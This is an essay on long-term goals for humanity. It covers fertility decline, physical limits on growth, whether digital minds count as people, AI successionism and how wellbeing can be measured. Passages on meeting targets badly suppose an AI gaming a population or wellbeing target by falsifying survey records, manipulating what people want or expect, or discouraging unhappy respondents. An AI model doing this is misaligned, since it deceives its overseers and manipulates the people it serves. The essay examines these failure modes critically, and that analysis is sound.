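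Arenberg and colleagues' main argument is that a group with above-replacement fertility can still shrink if too many of its children don't follow their parents in wanting large families. Suppose each woman in the group has 1.2 daughters, and 80% of the daughters grow up to want large families too. Each woman then has 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 successors in the group, so it shrinks without recruits.

In their fuller example, other women have 0.33 daughters on average, and a quarter of those daughters switch to the high-fertility group. At these rates, about three-quarters of women end up in that group, but the population still shrinks by about 1.3% per generation. If the group keeps 82% of its daughters instead of 80%, the population grows. The model is therefore a counterexample to the claim that inherited fertility must restore growth, but whether growth returns in practice depends on fairly small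 differences in how many children stay in the group.

Surveys so far point to decline. Arenberg and colleagues found falling fertility in all but two of 48 mostly developing countries, which together hold about 45% of the world's people. Fertility was also falling in all 16 groups of Indian women they compared, divided by region, religion, education and whether they lived in a city. In the United States, religious women have more children than others, but in both groups, women born in the 1970s had about 20% fewer children over their lifetimes than those born in the 1940s. The share of Americans who call themselves religious also fell, from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019.

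In *Composition Beats Collapse*, Galiani and Sosa (2025) model parents who work to pass on their traditions, and fit the model to American and world data. In their simulations, religious communities that have many children and retain a high proportion of them become a larger share of the population, until the total population grows again.

The Amish are the usual example. They number only about 400,000, mostly in the United States, but they have large families and most of their children stay Amish, so their population doubles roughly every twenty years. At that pace there would be 8 billion Amish in a little under 300 years. They would presumably run out of farmland long before then, and their way of life might not survive the move to cities.

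The economist Robin Hanson, in *How Long Will Population Fall?*, finds it suspicious that selection would reverse the decline now when it hasn't during the past few centuries of falling fertility. One possible answer is that reliable contraception is new. When sex usually led to children, a strong desire for them had less effect on how many a couple had, so selection for that desire was weaker.

Arenberg and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument about the next century, but it is much less clear that they are right about the next thousand years. Permanent decline would require every high-fertility group to start having fewer children or see too many of them leave, and a single exception could restore growth.

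### How AI could affect births

Collins and Page listed robotics, AI and very attractive virtual reality among future changes that could raise or lower fertility. Researchers still have little direct evidence about AI's effect, so predictions are based mostly on what they know about why births have fallen.

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick examined housing costs, income, childcare and women's education, among other explanations, and found that none accounts for the whole pattern. They conjecture that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. AI could affect both. A household robot would take over much of the work of raising a third child, but an AI companion and a robot carer would make it easier to grow old without children.

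Money alone doesn't seem to be enough. Singapore has committed close to 7 billion Singapore dollars to marriage and parenthood incentives in the 2026 financial year, as Aris reports, yet its fertility rate fell to 0.87 children per woman in 2025. Geruso and Spears found that policies to encourage births can greatly change a year's fertility figures while hardly changing how many children women have over their lives. This can happen if couples have children sooner but don't have more of them. Lifetime fertility, measured for women born in the same years, has not rebounded anywhere it has fallen low.

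More free time might not be enough either. *Long-term population projections* points to India, where fertility has dropped below replacement although women have children young and relatively few have jobs. Even if AI made everyone rich and took over their work, people might still want only one or two children. The best reason to doubt this is that no government has been able to offer parents anything like what advanced AI might, such as tireless help at night.

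### The limits of space and energy

Even if fertility recovers, exponential growth cannot last. At 1% a year the population doubles about every 70 years, and starting from 8.3 billion it would pass these milestones:

| Population | Years needed at 1% a year | Time light needs |
|---|---|---|
| Bezos's trillion people in the solar system | About 480 | About 4 hours to reach Neptune |
| 10 billion around each of the Milky Way's 100 billion stars | About 2,600 | About 100,000 years to cross the galaxy |
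| The same in each of 20 billion galaxies | About 5,000 | Billions of years to reach most of them |

The second milestone is impossible on that schedule because settlers could not reach the stars in time. After t years of travel at a top speed v, settlers are at most a distance vt from Earth, so everyone lives inside a sphere of volume (4/3)π(vt)³. If each cubic light-year can support only a limited number of people, the population can grow no faster than the cube of the time, so doubling the time allows at most eight times as many people.

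Cubic growth keeps slowing down as a percentage. After t years, the volume of the sphere grows by about 3/t a year, which is 1% after 300 years, 0.3% after a thousand and 0.003% after 100,000. The limit is tighter within the Milky Way, because the galaxy is a fairly flat disc and settlers who reach its top and bottom can spread only sideways.

Packing people more tightly would prolong growth for a surprisingly short time. Bostrom's figures imply that about 10^16 times as many simulated lives as biological ones are possible. If simulated people counted as human, growth at 1% a year would use up the extra room in about 3,700 years.

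Even cubic growth can't continue forever, because the accelerating expansion of the universe limits how much space people can settle. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord calculates that a ship leaving today at almost the speed of light could never reach a galaxy more than about 16.5 billion light-years away, because the space in between grows too quickly. The region within that distance contains around 20 billion galaxies, less than a twentieth of those in the observable universe, and a few more become unreachable every year. Settlers who maintained half the speed of light could reach only about an eighth as many. The reachable galaxies contain a finite amount of matter and energy, so the population has a maximum, however efficiently people use those resources.

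The physicist Freeman Dyson argued in *Time Without End* (1979) that a population of fixed size could last forever. He imagined beings who run at ever lower temperatures as the universe cools, thinking more slowly and using less energy for each thought. They would hibernate for long periods to get rid of waste heat. In this way, they could have infinitely many thoughts on a finite store of energy. Dyson calculated that a society as complex as present-day humanity would need a total of only about as much energy as the Sun gives off in eight hours.

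Dyson wrote before astronomers discovered in 1998 that the universe's expansion is accelerating. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman re-examined his argument in *Life, the Universe, and Nothing* (2000). In an accelerating universe, space has a minimum temperature, a tiny fraction of a degree above absolute zero. Once the beings have cooled that far, each thought uses at least a fixed amount of energy, and they eventually run out of energy. Krauss and Starkman also argued that even without acceleration, hibernation wouldn't let the beings survive forever, because they would need an alarm clock to wake them, and it would use energy too. They concluded that conscious life can last an astronomically long time but not forever.

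These conclusions could change, because recent galaxy surveys contain hints that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, may be weakening. If it faded away, people could reach more galaxies, and Dyson's scheme would have one less obstacle. The speed of light would still rule out permanent exponential growth.

### What "indefinitely" could still mean

The simplest weaker reading of "the population should grow indefinitely" is that it should grow until it reaches a limit on resources, rather than for infinite time. This is possible in principle and would allow an enormous number of people. But the limit is imprecise, because it depends on technology, on how much each person uses and on how much people leave for other species or for AI. For example, a government that wanted to stop at 10 billion could say that its citizens had reached the limit for the lives they wanted to lead.

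Another reading is that the population should never go into permanent decline, which is close to the stabilisation that Spears and Geruso want. If Krauss and Starkman are right, even this needs an end date, such as when the last stars burn out. It is also hard to check, because people living through a decline can't know whether their descendants will reverse it. A minimum population would be easier to monitor. But a fixed group of ageless people who never had another child could satisfy both versions, and many who want humanity to grow would find that world sad.

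The condition could also apply to the total number of people who have ever lived. That total rises with every birth, so a village with one baby a year would satisfy the condition even if nobody lived anywhere else. Requiring a very large final total would be more demanding, and closer to what supporters of the total view care about. If people didn't age, counting years of life would make more sense, since a person who lives for 10,000 years adds only one to the number of lives. A stable population that lasts long enough can reach a large total of lives or years of life.

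## Who would count as human?

Census takers today rarely have to ask whether somebody is human. Advanced AI could make the question common, and the answer could determine whether the human population is growing or dying out. Suppose that in 2200 there are 5 billion people with ordinary bodies, down from a peak of 10 billion, and 50 billion digital minds (minds that run on computers). The human population has grown more than fivefold since the peak if digital minds count as human, and has halved if they don't.

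### Hard cases

People with implants seem to be an easy case. A census counts people with pacemakers, and a brain implant like Neuralink's seems no different. But suppose surgeons replaced a woman's neurons with electronic parts, a few at a time over ten years, while she went on working and seeing her friends. If only biological humans count, she must stop counting at some point, and any such point looks arbitrary.

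Genetic changes raise a similar problem. Biologists often define a species as a group whose members can breed with one another. If parents gave their children an extra pair of chromosomes to carry new genes, those children might be unable to have children with unaltered people. By that definition they would be a new species, even if they grew up alongside unaltered relatives.

An upload would be a copy of a person's mind, made by scanning the brain in enough detail to run it as software. It would remember a childhood but have no body. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* argues that uploads would differ enough from biological humans to be a new species, and that they could share memories and personality traits until the boundaries between them became porous. If two uploads merged completely, the population would fall by one even though no one had clearly died.

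Other digital minds would not descend from any particular person, though they might learn from human writing, which would give them a kind of cultural ancestry.

Four rules for who counts give different answers:

| Who counts | Altered descendants | People with implants | One upload | A million copies of it | A digital mind built from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology: anyone with a living human body | Yes, up to some degree of change | Yes, while enough of the body remains | No | None | No |
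| Descent: anyone who comes from humans | Yes | Yes | Probably | A million | Only if cultural ancestry counts |
| Psychological continuity: anyone born human, or whose mind continues that of someone who was | Yes | Yes | Yes | One, at least at first | No |
| Moral status: anyone who matters morally as much as a person does | Yes | Yes | If it has that status | A million or none | If it has that status |

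Over long periods, the descent rule would count descendants as human even if they were too different from us. Humans descend from fish, for example, but people don't consider human population growth a success for fish.

Psychological continuity can't be the only test for who counts as human, because a newborn baby doesn't continue anybody's mind. The table therefore adds people who were born human. Continuity also gives an unstable answer about copies. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) leaves open whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running in a second place. It makes some sense to call a million uploads one person just after the copying, when they share every memory. Ten years later, one may be a judge and another a convicted fraudster, and it would be odd to record them as the same citizen.

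Counting everyone with moral status would measure who matters morally rather than who is human, though it seems the fairest test. If the ability to feel is enough for moral status, the population already includes more than 20 billion chickens. Requiring personhood would exclude them. *Artificial Persons* (2026) defends personhood over sentience as the test of what matters most about AI systems, partly because the dispute about machine sentience shows no sign of ending. But if personhood requires abilities such as reasoning about one's own life, newborn babies don't qualify, so a census would need an exception to include them.

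### One mind or many?

Even people who agree that digital minds count may disagree about how many there are. One AI model can hold thousands of conversations at once. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which draws on work by the philosopher David Chalmers, notes that if such systems are conscious, there might be one subject for every active conversation, or one for every virtual instance that persists over time.

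Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a household assistant that makes 17 copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, and ask whether it is then one agent or 18. They want to know whom the law should hold liable for harm. They propose a kind of company that humans own and AIs run. Since the company's property would be useful for almost any goal, the AIs in charge would have a strong incentive to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, so the law could treat the whole company as one agent. This may work for assigning liability, but it would be a poor rule for a census, because ten thousand conscious AIs working for one company would count as one.

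*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, by Shiller (2026) of the research group Rethink Priorities, projects that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. The estimate mainly counts the roles that AI systems fill, so a single model that acts as a virtual friend to a hundred people counts as a hundred minds. It covers systems that appear to have traits such as stable goals, a coherent personality and the ability to learn, whether or not they are conscious. These systems are candidates for a population count, but a stricter rule might exclude all of them.

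*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, asked when digital minds together would have as much capacity for welfare as a thousand, a million or a billion humans. Its designers considered giving respondents a rule for telling one digital mind from another but struggled to find a suitable one. Asking about total welfare capacity avoids counting individuals, but it requires comparing a machine's wellbeing with a person's.

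Better science may not settle who counts either. *A Structural Framework for Succession* (2026) distinguishes the continuity an observer can trace between an earlier system and a later one, such as shared circuits or records, from the decision to recognise the later one as the same entity. If recognition is a decision, someone has to make it, and a government with a falling birth rate and a population growth target would have an obvious motive to count more entities as human.

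### Outnumbered by software

If uploads and their copies counted as human, they could quickly outnumber biological humans. A population that started with one upload and doubled every day would exceed the number of people alive today after 33 days, if there were enough computers to run it.

Shulman and Bostrom also expect digital minds to take few resources to support. In their example, the energy that could keep one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. A digital mind might also think thousands of times faster than a person. At a thousand times human speed, 8.3 million digital minds would experience as much time each year as everyone now alive.

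Their lives might also be happier. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of having any more offspring, while no single meal affects its reproduction as much. Engineers would be free to design minds whose pleasures are as intense as the worst pains. On other theories of wellbeing, a mind's life might go well because it has very strong friendships, or desires that are very easy to satisfy, such as wanting someone to press a particular red button once.

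A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that the paper's argument conflates two ways digital minds could outweigh humans. A single mind might get more wellbeing from a given amount of resources than any human could, or a large number of ordinary minds might outweigh humans collectively. Fast copying makes only the second possible. The distinction matters for a population target because a headcount doesn't measure how happy anyone is. Copying alone is enough for digital minds to outnumber humans in the count, and making the smallest minds that qualify would raise it with the fewest resources.

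Weighting minds by their abilities reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Shiller scores a system from 1 to 3 on each of five traits, adds up the scores and squares the total, so a mind with the lowest score on every trait gets a ninth of the weight of one with the highest. If the lowest-scoring minds cost less than a ninth as much to build as the highest-scoring ones, building them would still raise the weighted count more for the same money.

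Equal treatment would then leave humans worse off. Suppose a government has enough money to pay 10 billion people $10,000 a year each. If 990 billion digital minds arrive with an equal claim and the budget stays the same, everyone gets $100 a year. That might be plenty for a digital mind, but a person would starve on it. Under one mind, one vote, the digital minds could also outvote humans in every election.

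Shulman and Bostrom compare this with a world where people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Societies would surely limit how many babies each person made, or require parents to set aside money for each baby first. If people could copy themselves, societies might also make each person share a single vote with their copies. If such limits would be acceptable for humans with these powers, they may be acceptable for digital minds too. A million copies could then count as a million for preventing cruelty but as one in an election, so a society may need several headcounts. A win condition based on population would have to specify which one has to grow.

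### Should AI succeed humanity?

Some people would be content for the number of biological humans to fall to zero. Successionism is the view that AI may, or should, take over from humanity. The best-known dispute over it took place at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2013, as Isaacson (2023) recounts in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*. Musk warned that AI might make humans irrelevant or extinct. Google's co-founder Larry Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed humans, even in consciousness, since that would just be the next stage of evolution. Musk called human consciousness a precious flicker of light in the universe. Page answered that machine consciousness would be just as valuable and accused Musk of favouring his own species, and Musk replied that he was indeed "pro-human".

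Musk told a harsher version in court in April 2026, while suing OpenAI. He dated the conversation to 2015 (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). He testified that Page said it would be fine if AI wiped out all humans "so long as artificial intelligence survives" (The Indian Express, *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*). A jury rejected the lawsuit the following month (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Musk was using the quarrel to explain why OpenAI exists, so his testimony is weak evidence of what Page believes.

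Others have publicly stated similar views. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella held a symposium in San Francisco in 2025 on a "worthy successor", an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would gladly let it determine the future of life, according to a report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his AI research, compares AIs to children, whom parents would not want to switch off for misbehaving. Asked whether he could accept AIs wiping out humanity, he replied that he saw nothing sacred about human DNA, according to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*.

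*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) finds that successionist ideas are gaining momentum, and notes that some successionists explicitly oppose harming people. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls for a new humanism before the successionists win. It quotes Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, who wants AI to be a tool that allows human flourishing. One explanation for the spread of successionism, from *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, is that the risks of AI are painful to think about, and people feel better if they can see replacement as heroic or inevitable. That may be true, but it wouldn't show that successionism is wrong.

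The best argument for succession starts from the idea that what makes human lives worth having, such as love, understanding and enjoyment, doesn't obviously depend on being made of cells. If two beings have the same abilities and conscious experience, it seems unfair to rank one lower because it runs on silicon. Parents already hand the world to successors they can't control, and many hope their children will be wiser than they were. If people freely chose to have few children, as they seem to be doing anyway, and left behind a civilisation of wise and happy machines, nobody would have been killed or cheated, and the future might contain far more of what people value.

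An opponent of replacement can accept almost all of this, because a reason to create good digital lives is not a reason to end human ones. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, all to digital minds, or 99.99% to digital minds and the rest to humans. For someone who wants the greatest total wellbeing, the split is about 99.99% as good as leaving nothing for humans. If 20 billion galaxies are within reach, the humans' 0.01% would be 2 million galaxies. Replacement therefore gains very little over the split, and if there is even a 10% chance that the machines are not conscious, successionists would be accepting a 10% chance that no conscious beings remain.

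Loyalty to humans is a weaker basis for opposing succession. Shulman and Bostrom point out that people have used similar appeals to justify oppressing other groups, and that someone who favours those close to them might have to put an AI colleague ahead of a human stranger. *Eigenism* (2026) appeals to connection without favouring a species. It gives the most moral weight to individuals who bring something irreplaceable to a community. On this view, large numbers of interchangeable AI agents could not make up for the loss of human civilisation, but AIs that had become part of society could count for a lot.

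The case for sharing seems stronger than the case for replacement, but it assumes that sharing would last. Shulman and Bostrom consider making it last the harder problem, since humans would have to keep their 0.01% of resources while vastly outnumbered. They suggest ensuring that most of the digital minds created want to preserve the arrangement, but acknowledge that there may be something wrong with engineering a population to consent.

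### Meeting the target badly

Even if everyone agreed to count only biological humans, Goodhart's law would still apply to a target of 1% growth a year. A powerful AI system that had to meet the target might look for the easiest way to add 83 million humans in the first year.

Frozen embryos would be a very easy way to raise the population count. They are alive and biologically human, and in 2024 the Alabama Supreme Court ruled that they count as children under the state's wrongful death law. A clause that counts only people who have been born would exclude embryos but not people kept asleep in tanks from birth, so it should also require a waking life.

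Rapid turnover is another loophole, especially if uploads count. A company could delete each upload after a week and replace it with a fresh copy, and the headcount would never fall. To rule this out, the condition could forbid ending a life to make room for another, or set a minimum life expectancy.

Romania's government tried to compel births in 1966 by banning most abortions and making contraceptives hard to get. Fertility nearly doubled within a year, from about 1.9 children per woman to 3.7, then fell back as people found ways around the law. Many women died after unsafe abortions, and orphanages filled with unwanted children. A clause requiring that parents freely choose every birth would rule out such policies, but it may make the growth target impossible to meet. If women who are free to choose have 1.5 children each on average, the population will shrink, and a system that must achieve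 both growth and free choice has a reason to influence what people want. For example, an AI companion might spend years gently encouraging its owner to have a third child without breaking the rule.

Minimal lives are harder to exclude. A trillion people could live in small capsules on nutrient paste and a mild sedative, all of them awake for part of the day and born to willing parents. On the total view, this could even count as an improvement if each life were slightly better than nothing. The obvious solution is to require a minimum level of wellbeing. It would have to apply to individuals rather than the average, because a few ecstatic people could make up for many miserable ones in an average. It would also have to allow exceptions, because some people in any large population will have terrible luck, and no possible world would pass otherwise. A workable version might require that all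 but a very small share of people have good lives, and checking this would require a way to tell how well a life is going.

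## What is flourishing, and can it be measured?

People who want humanity to flourish disagree about what makes a life go well. Today the disagreement often matters little in practice, because someone with good friends and work they like usually enjoys their days and gets much of what they want. A superintelligence could give people any one of these things without the others. People relying on an account of wellbeing that works well enough now might therefore mistake a terrible future for a success.

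### Four accounts of a good life

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* divides theories of wellbeing into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories. A fourth account, common in development economics, concerns capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be.

Hedonism is the view that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures by how intense they are and how long they last. Suppose an oyster feels 1 unit of pleasure a year and a very happy person feels 1,000. The person would have 80,000 units after 80 years, and an oyster that lived for 100,000 years would have 100,000, so hedonism implies that the oyster would have the better life. Many people would choose the human life however long the oyster lived.

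A superintelligence that measured flourishing as Bentham did, by adding up pleasures and subtracting pains, would have little reason to give people interesting lives. It could keep everyone in bed with a device that stimulated the pleasure circuits of their brains, and a hedonist would have to count this as a success.

The American philosopher Robert Nozick described a more attractive version in 1974. His experience machine would give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel or bringing about world peace. You wouldn't know you were in it, and it would never break down. Nozick thought plugging in for life would be a big mistake, because people want to do certain things and be a certain way, and the machine would only make them feel as if they did and were.

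The example is less decisive than it looks, because some of the reluctance to plug in may be attachment to the life one already has. If you learned that you had been in the machine since birth, and that the life outside was unfamiliar, you might prefer to stay. Hedonists add that the intuition against the machine may only reflect a useful habit of caring about novels and friends for their own sake, since people who chase pleasure directly tend to get less of it. But a win condition has to be acceptable to people who are not hedonists, and many of them would refuse to plug in.

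On a desire theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. This explains what is wrong with the experience machine, since someone who wants to write a novel doesn't get what they want by hallucinating that they wrote one. Economists like desire theories because they can infer preferences from people's choices, whereas pleasure is hard to observe.

One problem with defining flourishing as satisfied desire is that an AI can satisfy a desire by changing it. If a million people want to live by the sea and there is room for a thousand, it could persuade the rest to prefer the desert. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but makes people wake every morning with a strong desire for more, which they can always get free. Each dose satisfies a desire, so the simplest desire theory implies that the addiction improves their lives. By the same reasoning, an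 AI companion would improve people's lives by making them crave a daily conversation and then supplying it.

Some philosophers have tried to repair the theory by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole. This deals with the addict, who presumably never wanted to become one. Others count only the desires a person would have if fully informed. John Rawls described a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and still wants above all to count blades of grass. This may be a good life for her if she came to the desire by herself, but that is harder to believe if an AI with nothing else to offer her spent her childhood encouraging it. Where a desire came from seems to matter, but parents and teachers shape desires too, and nobody has a precise rule for which influences are acceptable.

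Objective list theories hold that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people even if they don't enjoy or want them. An AI working from such a list could make every adult study physics until noon and spend the afternoon with a friend it had chosen for them. One way to prevent this is to add autonomy to the list. Another is to hold that these goods benefit people only when they also enjoy or want them, so the physics lessons would not benefit someone who hates physics.

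Someone also has to decide what counts as flourishing. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026), for example, starts from a religious account of the good life that many people would not accept as a standard for everyone.

The capability approach, developed by the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, judges people's well-being by what they are able to do and be. In Sen's example, someone who is fasting eats as little as someone who is starving, but only the person who is fasting could choose to eat. The approach avoids imposing goods on people because it leaves them free to turn those goods down. But it would wrongly approve a future where people have every option and use none of them. AI might offer everyone music lessons, perfect health and a trip to Mars, while they spend sixteen hours a day watching short videos.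 A defender can answer that people who can't stop watching don't really have the other options, but then someone has to decide which of the unused options were real.

### Asking people how their lives are going

Researchers who measure wellbeing mostly avoid choosing between these theories and ask people how they are doing. The best-known question is the Cantril ladder, which the American psychologist Hadley Cantril devised in the 1960s. Respondents imagine a ladder with steps from 0 to 10, where the top is the best possible life for them and the bottom is the worst, and say which step they are on. The World Happiness Report ranks countries by the answers, and Finland came top in 2026 for the ninth year running.

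The image of a ladder seems to make people think about money and status. *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder* (Padgett, Felton and colleagues, 2026) compared the ladder with a plainer question about how satisfied people are with life as a whole. In all 22 countries, answers to the satisfaction question correlated more strongly with what people said about their health, relationships, sense of meaning and so on. But on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average correlation with those other answers was 0.72 in Hong Kong and only 0.24 in Kenya. Any single question therefore misses much more in some places than in others.

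Padgett and colleagues used data from the Global Flourishing Study, which researchers at Harvard and Baylor University lead and the polling company Gallup carries out. VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Flourishing Study*, describe its design and first results. The plan is to survey the same people every year for five years. The first wave, mostly in 2023, covered 202,898 people in 22 countries, with samples that represent each country's adults. The main index averages twelve answers on a scale from 0 to 10, two for each of six areas of life:

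| Area | What the two questions ask about |
|---|---|
| Happiness | Satisfaction with life; how happy the person usually feels |
| Health | Physical health; mental health |
| Meaning | Whether what they do is worthwhile; whether they understand their purpose |
| Character | Whether they always act to promote good; whether they can give up happiness now for more later |
| Relationships | Whether they are content with their relationships; whether these are as satisfying as they would like |
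| Financial stability | Worry about monthly expenses; worry about safety, food or housing |

Indonesia had the highest average, at 8.10, and Japan the lowest, at 5.89. The United States scored 7.11 and the United Kingdom 6.79. These differences may partly reflect how people in different cultures use the scale, though Japan also does badly on yes-or-no questions. People in richer countries tended to report less meaning in their lives. This is a reason to doubt that flourishing will follow automatically once AI makes everybody rich, though it doesn't show that economic growth destroys meaning.

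The finding about age is also troubling, because young adults seem to have lost an advantage they used to have. Earlier research had mostly found a U shape, with the young and the old more satisfied than the middle-aged. In this study, average scores were flat at about 7.0 between the ages of 18 and 49, then rose to 7.36 among people of 80 and over. Baylor University's *World's Largest Study of Human Flourishing Opens Its Data to the Public* (2026) announced the public release of two waves of data in April. According to this press release, quoted in *The Shape of Joy* (2026), people aged 18 to 24 had the lowest scores in many countries. Only later waves can show whether they will become happier as they age.

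Keeping track of the same people has proved difficult. Padgett, Cowden and colleagues (2026), in *Cohort update*, report that the late addition of mainland China raised the first wave to 207,919 people, of whom 62.0% took part in the second wave and 53.6% in the third. In Hong Kong, only 12.9% took part in the third. People who missed the second wave were on average more than eight years younger than those who stayed, and had been slightly less happy with their lives in the first wave. Statisticians can correct for some of this by giving more weight to remaining participants who resemble those who dropped out.

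### Scores over centuries

A win condition may have to hold for centuries, and over that time a survey score from 0 to 10 could mislead even if everyone answered honestly.

One reason is that people get used to their circumstances. Suppose everybody reports a score of 7 plus the difference between their living conditions this year and the average of the previous ten years. If conditions improve by 0.1 points every year, they are always 0.55 points above that average, so the score stays at 7.55. If conditions worsen at the same rate, the score stays at 6.45, even after decades of decline. Real people adapt less completely, and many never get used to chronic pain. But partial adaptation would still hide much of a slow change.

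The scale also stops at 10, so Indonesia's average of 8.10 could rise by only 23%, however much people's lives improved. Surveys can probably distinguish a good world from a miserable one, but they couldn't show whether a very good world had become a thousand times better.

The meaning of "the best possible life" changes too. A farmer in 1800 might have put himself at 8 because the best life he could imagine was the same one with more land. If his descendants can live for a thousand years in perfect health, one who chose to live exactly as he did might answer 2. Researchers would record a large drop even though that way of life had not got worse. Keeping people ignorant of better lives would keep their scores up.

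Honest answers are also less likely if an AI has the job of raising the scores, because of Goodhart's law. The AI could falsify the records, but it could also raise the scores by spending years talking people into lower expectations, or by making the survey so tedious for unhappy people that they give up. Suppose 10% of a population score 3 and the rest score 8, so the average is 7.5. If half the unhappy people stop answering, the average rises to about 7.7 without anyone's life improving.

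### Testing AI for its effect on people

Researchers have begun to test how today's AI systems affect flourishing. Some grade how the systems behave in conversation, and others run randomised trials to measure their effects on users.

An early benchmark, *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025), asks AI models 1,229 questions. Other AI models, playing experts in different fields, grade the answers on seven dimensions, roughly the six areas of the Global Flourishing Study plus faith. They grade each answer on every relevant dimension, so advice about money can lose marks for its effect on character.

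*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tests models in longer conversations, using 809 measures of good or harmful behaviour, such as whether a model helps a student reason towards an answer or just does the homework. An AI playing a teenager or an adult talked to each of ten leading models, and another AI judged the results. Over 48,540 conversations, the models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the tests for it, but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of the tests for that. Human experts reviewed a sample, and a majority of them agreed with the AI judge in 83.3% of cases.

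These scores reveal a good deal about the models and much less about people, since a simulated teenager has no life to improve. Randomised trials come closer, and so far they have mostly found small effects or none:

- *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested an AI wellbeing app on American students for six weeks. Loneliness fell in both groups and fell slightly faster among students with the app, but the standardised effect was only 0.03, which is tiny.
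- *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had people spend at least ten minutes a day with a companion chatbot or on word games, for three weeks. The chatbot made no significant difference to loneliness or social health, though its users reported a stronger desire for social contact after one and two weeks.
- OpenAI and MIT randomly assigned people to text or voice versions of ChatGPT and to different kinds of conversation for four weeks. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) found that the heaviest users tended to be lonelier. But people chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have been the cause of heavy use instead of the result. The researchers had registered their questions in advance, as *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes.

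*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking. People felt 2.53 percentage points better after talking to the more relationship-seeking version, but the benefit shrank with each session and their psychosocial health didn't improve. A company that judged its chatbot by how people felt right after a conversation would have picked this version, even though it brought them no lasting benefit.

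Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, quoted in Huang's *Beyond optimization*, addresses this danger. It calls for Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, by bringing real value to people's lives. Six weeks is too short to check whether Claude does this, and the trials so far can't rule out slow effects over many years, or large effects on a few vulnerable people that disappear in an average.

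### Purpose when nobody needs to work

AI might benefit people in every other way and still leave them with nothing they need to do. In the Global Flourishing Study, people looking for work had an average flourishing score of 6.51, compared with 7.20 for employees. This is weak evidence about a world without jobs, because unemployed people today often lack money and status as well as work.

Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, considers a "post-instrumental" world, where no practical purpose requires human effort. Hammerton (2024), reviewing the book, explains that Bostrom thinks the loss of paid work is the easier problem. People could learn to fill their lives with hobbies, art, sport and conversation, as some leisured classes have. It would be harder if effort became pointless in private life too. Tiny robots could keep your body fit while you slept, and an AI could edit a new language into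 your brain, so you would have no practical reason to exercise or study.

Bostrom answers with what he calls "five rings of defence", some of which The Independent describes:

- Pleasure, which technology could make far more intense.
- Richer experience, for example through enhanced minds that see more in nature or quantum physics.
- Activities that people value for their own sake.
- Artificial purpose, which comes from goals that nobody needs to achieve, such as climbing Everest.
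- Sociocultural entanglement, where it matters to others who does something, as with a present that you make by hand for someone you love.

The last of these seems the most robust. If your grandmother knits you a scarf, you value it partly because she made it, even if a machine could knit a better one.

Artificial purpose may be more fragile. In his *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a computer that can predict from your genes and training exactly how much weight you will be able to lift in two years, which would remove most of the suspense from weightlifting contests. He also finds some of Bostrom's ideas gimmicky, such as one person promising to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climb makes a real difference to someone.

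Bostrom accepts that these lives would lack meaning according to a prominent theory by the philosopher Thaddeus Metz. Metz thinks a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which would be impossible if human effort were entirely redundant. Bostrom suggests that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough, and that intense pleasure and beauty could make up for any missing meaning. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh such goods against each other, so readers can't tell whether the pleasure and beauty would make up for the lost meaning.

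In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman agrees with the pessimists that meeting other people's needs is good in itself for the person who does it, so a world without needed work would lose something valuable. But he thinks family, friendship and new works of art could more than make up for it. He points out that most work is bad for the people who do it, and that it would be narcissistic to regret the end of disease because it left nobody to cure. He compares this loss to the disappearance of the dialects in the Alpine valley where his wife's parents live. People have good reason to grieve for the dialects, but few want to return to the poverty of the days when everyone spoke them.

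Bostrom suggests that loving parents might leave child-rearing to robots, which never lose their patience. Lederman is less sure, because the value of people looking after each other may outweigh their doing it worse. He can follow enough of today's science and art to feel part of a shared human effort, but his deepest fear is that a superintelligence's projects might be as incomprehensible to him as ours are to a cockroach.

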